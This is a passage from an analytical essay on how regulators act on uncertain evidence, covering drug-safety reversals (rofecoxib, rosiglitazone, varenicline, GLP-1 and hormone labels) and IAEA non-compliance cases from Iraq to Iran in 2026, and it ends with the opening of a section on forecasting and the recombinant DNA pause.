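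The answer came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps, which compared a 25 mg dose with placebo in 2,586 patients. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives rates of 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, or one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. Naproxen could not explain the difference because the comparison was with placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. The investigators first reported that the risk appeared only after 18 months, which would have explained how earlier, shorter trials could miss it. They retracted that claim in 2006 because the correct statistical test did not support it.

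Two months after the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that the danger had been evident by the end of 2000. They pooled the trials completed by then, with 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and found that patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The increase did not clearly depend on whether rofecoxib was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or placebo.

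Merck could cite its own 2001 pooled analysis, which covered more than 28,000 patients and found an excess of cardiovascular events only against naproxen. Against placebo the ratio was 0.84, but the interval reached 1.38, so the analysis could not exclude a moderate increase. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a study of British patient records, estimated a 48% increase in the drug's second year on the market and 46% in its third. The link became statistically significant only in the third year, because the number of cases had grown while the estimate barely changed. This delay does little to support Merck, since it reflects how long doctors' data took to become conclusive and gives little indication of when the risk began.

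Jüni's group was right that there was enough evidence to act on by early 2001. It is less clear that the evidence justified withdrawing the drug, since a large share of the heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, which used a double dose. The delay harmed patients in either case. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, although some of those patients fell ill before anyone had VIGOR's results.

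### Rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In early trials, people taking it had slightly more heart problems, so in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study of heart disease, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. That study, the RECORD trial, took nine years to report.

In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials with 27,847 participants, many of them unpublished trials from the manufacturer's own registry. They found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone (confidence interval 3% to 98%). The result depended on 86 heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group and 72 in the somewhat smaller control group, and none of the trials was designed to study the heart. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase was no longer significant under other,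 arguably better, statistical corrections. Friedrich and colleagues tried several methods in *Rosiglitazone* (2009). In a response printed with that paper, Singh and Loke defended their own analysis of four longer trials, which had found a 42% increase, by arguing that every method gave a similar increase.

In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk of heart attack, and 22 to 1 that it should stay on sale. Both votes fit the threshold rule. The agency added a boxed warning that November, which was about the strongest action the evidence could support.

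In the RECORD trial, published in 2009, 4,447 patients were assigned to either rosiglitazone plus a standard drug or two standard drugs, and were followed for an average of 5.5 years. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the groups had almost identical rates of hospitalization or death from heart and circulatory disease (a ratio of 0.99). For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase reported in 2007.

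Critics also questioned the design because doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and this could have affected which events they reported. Singh and Loke add that in a trial meant to show that two treatments are equally safe, counting patients in their original group after they have stopped the drug can give false reassurance because it makes the groups look more alike.

On 23 September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients whom other drugs could not help, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA had the manufacturer pay for an independent re-examination of the RECORD trial at Duke University, where specialists judged each heart attack, stroke and death again without knowing which treatment the patient had received. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the specialists confirmed the original findings. On 25 November 2013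 the FDA removed most of its restrictions, but Europe did not bring the drug back.

A moderate increase in heart attacks was still possible in 2013, so the US reversal did not prove the warning a false alarm, though it is sometimes described that way. The 2010 restrictions were defensible because they did patients little harm. Another drug of the same class, pioglitazone, lowered blood sugar just as well and had produced no similar alarm about heart attacks. But pioglitazone had its own danger. In a trial that ended in 2005, 14 of 2,605 patients taking it developed bladder cancer, against five of 2,633 on placebo after Singh and Loke excluded a benign tumour. They complain that patients heard of this only about five years later. Many patients who switched from rosiglitazone for safety will therefore not have known about the cancer risk.

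### Varenicline

The FDA approved varenicline (Chantix), a pill that helps people stop smoking, on 11 May 2006. Reports of depression and suicidal behaviour soon followed (Davies and Thomas, 2016, *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*). The FDA issued an advisory in 2008 and a boxed warning on 1 July 2009.

The reports were hard to interpret because stopping smoking can itself cause low mood and people with mental illness are more likely to smoke. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* notes that nearly half the patients in the reports had a psychiatric history. But suicide is irreversible, and nobody had properly tested the drug in people with mental illness, whom the early trials had largely excluded. In 2009 the FDA warned doctors and demanded a trial, and both steps were reasonable.

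The case for the boxed warning had weakened by 2011, after two FDA-sponsored studies of health records found no more psychiatric hospital admissions with varenicline than with nicotine replacement. Those studies would have missed anyone who became seriously distressed without going to hospital, and in 2014 most of the FDA's advisers voted to keep the warning until the trial's results were available.

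That trial, EAGLES, enrolled its first patient in late 2011. It randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, about half of them with a current or past psychiatric disorder, to one of four treatments for 12 weeks. Neither the smokers nor their doctors knew which treatment each smoker was taking.

| Treatment | Moderate or severe psychiatric event, no psychiatric history | The same, with psychiatric history | Stayed off cigarettes, weeks 9 to 24 |
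|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| Bupropion (another pill) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 4.9% | 9.4% |

Among people without a psychiatric history, varenicline users had the fewest events. Among people with a psychiatric history, the event rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only about 2,000 people on varenicline, the trial was too small to show whether the drug affects the risk of suicide itself. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

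In the meantime many smokers had gone without varenicline, the most effective treatment. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, a study of the health service for American veterans, found that the number of patients using varenicline each quarter fell from 32,581 to 10,182 in the year after the 2008 advisory. The boxed warning was a stronger step, but the fall in the year after it was much smaller, from 10,980 to 8,946.

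Some of these veterans probably switched to nicotine replacement, since about 18,000 more people were using it a year after the advisory. Based on the EAGLES figures, though, about 60 fewer of every 1,000 smokers would quit with patches than with varenicline. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* cites an estimate that varenicline could have prevented 17,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease between 2009 and 2016. That number depends heavily on how many smokers quit by other means, so it is best read as a sign that the loss was large.

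Varenicline use recovered only partly. Among veterans, it reached 18,909 a quarter by the end of 2018, 58% of its peak. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* reports that prescriptions in the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes had been rising before the FDA removed the boxed warning and levelled off afterwards.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's most recent reversals rest on very different amounts of evidence. On 13 January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, three weight-loss drugs in the GLP-1 class, which imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The labels had carried the warning since the drugs were approved, based only on reports about older weight-loss medicines.

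After receiving reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking GLP-1 drugs, the FDA began a review in July 2023. Single trials had too few cases to be informative, so its staff pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour (FDA, 2026). A study of insurance claims from 2.2 million people with diabetes found no more self-harm among those taking GLP-1 drugs than among those taking another type of diabetes drug. The trial finding is less certain for people with recent severe depression, because many of the weight-loss trials excluded them.

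Australia had gone the other way a few weeks earlier. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), asked its advisers about the same risk, and they found the evidence insufficient to support a link. They also noticed that labels within the drug class were inconsistent, according to the Australian Medical Association's *TGA safety warning on weight-loss drugs*. The TGA then made the labels consistent by adding the warning across the class, whereas the other regulator did so by removing it.

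The FDA has since given GLP-1 drugs a new warning on weaker trial evidence. On 9 November 2026 it required a warning about a rare condition that damages the optic nerve and can cause permanent loss of sight. FDA staff identified 15 probable cases in 126 trials with more than 134,000 patients, ten among GLP-1 users and five in the comparison groups, according to ABC News' *FDA orders new warning on GLP-1 drugs over rare eye condition* (2026). If the drugs had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The result is only about 1.5 times as likely if the drugs double the risk as if they have no effect, compared with a factor of 13 for rofecoxib.

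Most of the case therefore rests on other evidence, chiefly a 2024 study of patients prescribed semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy. Later studies gave mixed results, and Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, says the data do not establish cause and effect. But a warning on the label does little harm if it doesn't put patients off the drug, and a patient who recognises sudden blindness in one eye as a possible side effect can stop taking it in time to protect the other eye.

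The FDA reversed its position on hormone therapy for menopause without a new trial. It had added the boxed warning in 2003, after the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large government-funded trial programme, found more strokes, blood clots and breast cancers among women taking combined hormone pills. In November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. It approved new labels for six products in February 2026 and for three more in October. Warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain further down the label, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

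The FDA's argument concerns age, since the average woman in the main WHI trial was 63 and most women seek treatment around 50. In its February announcement, the FDA said that in randomised studies, women who start treatment within ten years of menopause have fewer fractures and a lower overall death rate. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, went further and cited figures suggesting protection against heart disease and Alzheimer's, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

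WHI (2025) took no position on the boxed warning but replied that no similarly large trial had changed the balance of risks for pills. Its trials included 8,833 women in their fifties. Hormones did not raise these women's overall risk of heart and circulatory disease, but combined pills raised the risk of breast cancer at every age. The trial evidence therefore supports softening the heart warning for younger women, but not the breast cancer warning for women on combined pills. Vaginal oestrogen is a separate matter because the WHI never tested it, and the old warning extended the findings on pills to it.

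Writing for Public Citizen, Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026) say in *Outrage of the Month* that the decision was "based on opinion, not additional safety data". They object that the FDA relied on a hand-picked panel instead of a formal advisory committee and had not published its literature review by late February. These complaints are fair even about the parts of the decision that were right, because nobody outside the agency can check its reasoning. Demand responded much faster than it had with varenicline. Manufacturers doubled their output of oestrogen patches within a year, and pharmacies in some places still ran out.

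The FDA has a better basis for easing its warnings on testosterone. *Why testosterone therapy warning labels may soon change* (Coleman, 2026) describes this change as part of the same push for easier access to hormones. In 2015 the agency required manufacturers to test whether testosterone causes heart attacks and strokes. They reported results in 2023 from a trial of about 5,200 men, in which 7.0% of those on testosterone and 7.3% of those on placebo had a major cardiovascular event.

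### Who orders the trial

Regulators required RECORD, EAGLES and the testosterone trial, which the manufacturers had little reason to run on their own. Nobody required a trial of rofecoxib's effects on the heart, and the proof of harm came from a trial testing whether the drug prevented colon polyps. Partly because of rofecoxib, Congress changed the law in 2007 so that the FDA can order a trial after a drug is approved if side-effect reports and studies of health records would not answer the question.

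After the dispute over rosiglitazone, the FDA required makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not greatly increase heart risk. From December 2008, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval and normally below 1.3 afterward. If a drug does not affect heart risk, a company needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes and similar events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to rule out 1.3. The upper limit for heart attacks in RECORD was 1.63, which would have met the first requirement but not the second.

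The rule cost companies a great deal, and the trials it required found no other diabetes drug with the heart attack risk suspected of rosiglitazone. But the trials had an unplanned benefit, because one of them showed in 2015 that empagliflozin cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 38%. Doctors now prescribe it to protect the heart. In 2020 the FDA proposed dropping the two fixed limits.

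Strong regulatory action against a drug can also end the trial that would have shown whether the action was justified. The FDA had required rosiglitazone's manufacturer to compare it directly with pioglitazone and placebo in about 16,000 patients. The agency halted the trial in 2010, after roughly 1,300 had enrolled, because it was hard to justify giving volunteers a drug that regulators were about to restrict. No one has run the comparison since, and Europe and the United States still disagree about the drug.

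## Inspections and intelligence in nuclear safeguards

A drug regulator can order a trial, but the IAEA has no equivalent experiment to find out whether a government is making a bomb. Plant accounts are little help because their margin of error can exceed the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The agency therefore sends inspectors, but most of what they need to see is on the territory of the suspected government, which can refuse them visas, lock a building or demolish it. For this reason, safeguards law treats the agency's inability to check as a ground for action in its own right.

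### The non-compliance standard

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nearly all these agreements follow the model text in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Paragraph 19 lets the Board of Governors act if it finds that inspectors cannot confirm that the state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance past inspections provide, and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

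The Board can therefore find a state non-compliant without showing that material is missing, and such a finding does not prove that a secret weapons programme exists. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* explains that the agency only has to look for signs that material may be missing. In effect, the agency and the state share the burden. The agency has to raise a specific doubt, such as about uranium particles found where the state declared no uranium, and the state has to resolve it.

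The state bears part of the burden of proof because it controls the evidence. Its refusal to cooperate is also evidence, but how strong depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose 90% of states with something to hide would keep inspectors out of a suspect building, and 30% of innocent ones would do the same to protect military secrets. A refusal then triples the odds of guilt. An agency that had put the probability of guilt at 10% should raise it to 25%. That is far from proof, but it justifies demanding access because a missed bomb would do so much harm.

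A case begins when inspectors notice an inconsistency and ask the state to explain it. If the answer is unconvincing, they ask to visit places and take samples. The agency can also request a special inspection, which takes inspectors beyond the places they routinely visit. Inspectors need the state's agreement for this, but the Board can call on the state to comply without delay if the Board considers the matter "essential and urgent". If doubts remain, the Director General, who runs the agency, reports them to the Board. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance and whether to report it to the UN Security Council.

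Lawyers disagree about whether the Board must take that last step. The IAEA's Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, and New Paradigms Forum argues that this makes a report mandatory. But the Statute dates from 1956, and the passage concerns states that receive the agency's help, whereas paragraph 19 was written for the NPT and says "may". The Arms Control Association points out that the Statute also does not define non-compliance or give criteria for finding it. The Statute leaves that judgement to a political body. The Board has treated both the finding and the report as optional. Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that none of the cases had followed the process in the Statute and the agreements.

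### Iraq in 1991 and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had signed a safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the fuel for the declared research reactors and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site, and at secret plants elsewhere, were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

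After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing a convoy of lorries that carried huge magnets for separating uranium isotopes. In July the IAEA Board made its first finding of non-compliance. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had also started a crash project to extract bomb material from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting.

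The clean reports of the 1980s were accurate about the declared fuel, but they were no evidence about whether secret plants existed. Inspectors did not look where such plants would be, so they would have found nothing either way.

In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places. Broader routine powers required a new legal text, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can sign on top of their safeguards agreements. A state that signs must declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and any factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere. Swabs from walls and floors can pick up uranium particles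 too small to see, which show how far the uranium was enriched.

According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use if the state has a protocol. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors swabbed the laboratory equipment, and analysts worked out the age of the plutonium they found.

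The method relies on plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year and about 13.5% after three. Plutonium from a single batch should have a single age, but the plutonium on the swabs had several, which implied that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste did not match the declared product either.

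American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden the rest of the waste. When North Korea refused access, Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection in February 1993. His staff showed the photographs to the Board, which gave North Korea a month to comply. In March the government announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which only asked the government to reconsider leaving. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under a deal with the United States in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006.

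This was the inspectors' best piece of detective work. Of the violations Roberts reviews in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?*, it is the only one the agency detected itself. But the better evidence did not give the Board any more power over a government willing to leave the treaty.

The agency has not requested a special inspection against a state's wishes since the North Korean case. Its only other one, in Romania in 1992, was at the new government's request. The North Korean case probably explains part of this restraint, since a formal demand gives a state an occasion to withdraw from the treaty.

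### Using intelligence from member states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no spies, so it depends on governments, exiles and journalists for tips about secret sites. A few officials handle intelligence from member states. They compare it with inspection results, trade records, scientific papers and commercial satellite images, then question the accused state and ask to visit. The state that supplies the intelligence decides what to hand over and whether the accused government may see it. The agency can therefore end up asking a state to respond to documents that the state is not allowed to see.

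The most damaging allegations were wrong. In 2002 the United States and Britain said that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Their main evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges. In November the Security Council demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons, and inspectors returned. By 7 March 2003 they had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Council that they had found no sign of a revived programme, that the tubes were most likely for rockets and that the Niger documents were forgeries. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office 11 years before its date.

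Suppose a government had been 80% sure that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors with free access had a 20% chance of missing it. If they found nothing, the government should have been only 44% sure. A second independent search, equally thorough, that also found nothing would have lowered the figure to 14%. ElBaradei had asked for a few more months, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

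Iraq also shows the danger of placing the burden of proof on the accused. It had secretly destroyed much of its weapons equipment in 1991 and could not fully document the destruction, so its honest denials were hard to tell from lies. The inspectors got the right answer by testing specific claims, which is much fairer than asking a state to prove that nothing exists.

In the Syrian case, governments kept their intelligence from the agency. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates. American officials believed it was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help, but they did not release their evidence until April 2008. ElBaradei complained that nobody had told the agency before the bombing, when inspectors could have checked. By the time they arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Their samples still contained particles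 of processed uranium of a kind Syria had never declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused another visit.

The agency did not request a special inspection. In May 2011 it concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and reported the case to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025, after a change of government in Damascus, the agency reported finding uranium particles at a related site.

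Across these cases, intelligence was most useful when it identified a place where inspectors could take samples, because they cannot test an allegation about a government's intentions.

### The state-level concept and the charge of bias

The International Atomic Energy Agency used to apply much the same inspection goals to every plant of a given type. Under its "state-level concept", it now looks at each country as a whole. Analysts list the plausible ways that country could get enough material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long each would take and focus inspections on the quickest.

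This can also reduce the number of inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA is satisfied that the country has no secret plant for separating plutonium from the spent fuel, it can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times.

From 2012 Russia and several other states objected that the concept invited bias. They argued that two countries with identical plants could be treated differently because of what agency officials thought of their governments, and that much of what those officials knew might come from a few Western intelligence services. The agency replied in papers to the Board in 2013 and 2014 that it uses the same procedure for every state and considers only technical factors, including the country's nuclear facilities,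 its type of safeguards agreement and its record of cooperation. It also said that it checks outside information before relying on it, and that the concept gives inspectors no new legal rights.

The reply is convincing that inspectors, who have limited time, should spend more of it on a country with enrichment plants than on one with a single hospital reactor. It is less convincing about intelligence, because even a fair procedure will still open more cases against the rivals of the countries with the best intelligence services. Receiving intelligence from several governments is no safeguard either, since they may all be repeating one defector's claims.

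Physical samples offer better protection. The agency sends swabs to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so analysts do not know which state a swab came from. A laboratory result is much harder to slant than an assessment of a government's cooperation, and it doesn't depend on the original source.

### Iran from 2002 to 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Building them was not yet a clear breach, because the rule Iran then followed required a state to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In 2003, however, inspectors found that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had used some to test centrifuges. Iran renovated the test workshop before letting inspectors take swabs there, but the swabs still showed highly enriched uranium.

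In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden parts of its programme for 18 years, but that he had so far found no evidence of a link to weapons. The Board deplored the breaches without finding Iran in non-compliance. The United States wanted to refer Iran to the Security Council, but Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, and did not want to lose the deal. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006 (IAEA, 2025).

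By 2005 new evidence supported Iran's explanation that it had bought contaminated equipment. Particles on centrifuge parts that Pakistan had supplied for comparison matched most of the highly enriched uranium found in Iran. But in August 2005 Iran broke the deal by restarting a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It cited failures described in a report it had received 22 months earlier, in November 2003. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

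The evidence from 2003 justified the finding, but the collapse of the negotiations determined its date. Other countries' interests also mattered. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India said publicly that Congress would probably reject a planned nuclear deal with the country if it did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral.

Intelligence then became the main source of evidence. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals. In 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to answer the open questions. Most were resolved, but by June 2008 "possible military dimensions" remained the one major issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

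In 2011 the agency published a detailed assessment based on the documents, information from more than ten states and its own inquiries, and judged the material credible overall. Its final report, in December 2015, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. The Board closed the file the same month, although Iran had not fully answered every question. Closing it was one of the concessions made for the nuclear deal Iran had reached with six powers that July, which limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

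### Iran from 2018 to November 2026

In 2018 the United States left the deal, and Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel shared the papers, which helped lead inspectors to sites Iran had never declared. Using swabs, inspectors found processed uranium at one site in 2019 and at two more in 2020. Iran never gave an explanation that the agency found credible.

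On 31 May 2025 the agency sent its members a comprehensive report on these places, which the Board had requested six months earlier. The report concluded that three of the four had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, saying that Iran's failures since 2019 left the agency unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Saudi Gazette reported that three members voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of 35 in favour.

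The uranium traces concerned activity more than 20 years old, and the agency had known about the first of them for six years. A deadline in the 2015 deal partly explains the timing. Western governments had until October 2025 to restore the old UN sanctions, and a formal finding strengthened their case. They restored the sanctions in September. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for Israel's attack, which came the day after the vote. Israel had been planning the attack for months, so the vote can hardly have caused it. In the month of the attack, Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

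The bombing created a much larger problem than the old traces. Before it, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% preferred for weapons. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's 25 kg significant quantities. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. They have been unable to do so since June 2025.

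Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Since then, diplomacy has repeatedly raised and disappointed hopes of access:

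- In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, because of security concerns and because the agency had not condemned the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reported.
- In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution on the agency's reporting duties. The resolution's sponsors had said that it created no new obligations for Iran.
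- On 29 January 2026 the agency wrote to Iran that, without declarations and access, it would not be able to conclude that there had been no diversion, according to the IAEA (2026). A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February.
- On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded access but stopped short of a referral. The following week the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's statement that inspections would go ahead.
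- Inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites, and on 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

The September resolution reaffirmed findings of non-compliance from June 2025 and June 2026, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran replied that there was no breach, because the attacks had caused the circumstances the Board called violations.

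In November the agency reported that its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board's meeting on 19 November that there was no technical obstacle to a visit. By the end of the month Iran was still refusing, and wanted the agency to condemn the strikes first, according to *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (ANI, 2026).

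Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it would have been before the attacks. A state with nothing to hide may also refuse if it fears that inspectors' findings will help an enemy choose targets. If 95% of guilty states and 70% of innocent ones would refuse in that position, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by less than 1.4. The legal test is still met, because the agency cannot verify the stock. Strong action can also be justified even if the probability of guilt rises only slightly, because the material would be enough for about ten bombs.

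Iran could reduce the doubt without admitting inspectors by reporting in writing what happened to the uranium, as its agreement requires. It can object that a written report would show its enemies where to attack. The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, which is a sensible response to that fear, but Iran has not taken up the suggestion.

### How votes and politics decided the timing

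South Korea broke its agreement but never received a formal finding. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, and had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. ElBaradei called this a matter of serious concern. In November, the Board noted the breaches in a chairman's statement without taking a vote.

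There were reasons for leniency. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb, the experiments were over, and the government had disclosed them itself. But the agreement has no exemption for small breaches. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* points out that Iran exploited the inconsistent handling of such cases, and South Korea's status as an American ally made the charge of favouritism easy to believe.

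The Board already had a better way to be lenient, which was to find a state in non-compliance but report it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". It did this with Libya three months after the country gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003. It had treated Romania in much the same way, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, and the Council took no action in either case.

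| Case | Agency gave the Board strong evidence | Board found non-compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June to July 1991 | July 1991 | Weeks |
| North Korea | February 1993 | April 1993 | About five weeks |
| Iran, hidden imports and tests | June 2003 | September 2005 | 27 months |
| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | Three months |
| South Korea | September 2004 | Never | |
| Syria | November 2008 | June 2011 | 31 months |
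| Iran, undeclared sites | November 2019 | June 2025 | 67 months |

How quickly the Board acted did not depend on the strength of the evidence. It moved quickly on Iraq, which had just lost a war; North Korea, which had rejected a formal demand; and Libya, which had confessed. It moved slowly where influential members hoped for a deal or the accused country had friends on the Board. Some of the delay over Syria and over Iran's undeclared sites was reasonable, because inspectors were still asking for access and explanations. But the 2005 finding against Iran relied on a report that members had received almost two years earlier.

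Findlay thinks that skilful diplomacy serves these cases better than a rigid formula, and the first Iranian delay supports this. While the Board held back, Iran suspended enrichment and inspectors had wider access under the Additional Protocol. Both ended within weeks of the referral in February 2006. But the delay also let Iran describe the eventual finding as a punishment for restarting a plant, which did not itself breach its safeguards agreement. The Board could avoid much of this problem by making the finding as soon as the evidence supports it and using its discretion only over the referral, as it did with Libya.

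## Forecasts made before harm is seen

A forecast concerns harm that nobody has seen yet, whereas an inspector's swab or a patient's illness is evidence of something that has already happened. A body acting on a forecast can draw on four kinds of evidence: a mechanism that explains how the harm would come about, small early cases of the same harm or something close to it, trends in how fast a technology is spreading or improving, and expert judgment on whatever the data leave open.

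Of the kinds of evidence used to forecast harm, a proposed mechanism is the easiest to produce and the easiest to overrate. Suppose a laboratory bacterium can start an epidemic only if it picks up a dangerous gene, escapes, survives in a human gut, makes the gene's product and spreads to other people. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of an epidemic is about 3%, even though every step sounds plausible. A mechanism can also lead people to underestimate the risk, since harm may arrive by a route that nobody listed. Early cases are stronger evidence because they show that at least some of the steps happen.

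### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. The closest precedent was reassuring, because SV40 had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine in the 1950s and scientists who met in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancer among the several million people who had received contaminated doses.

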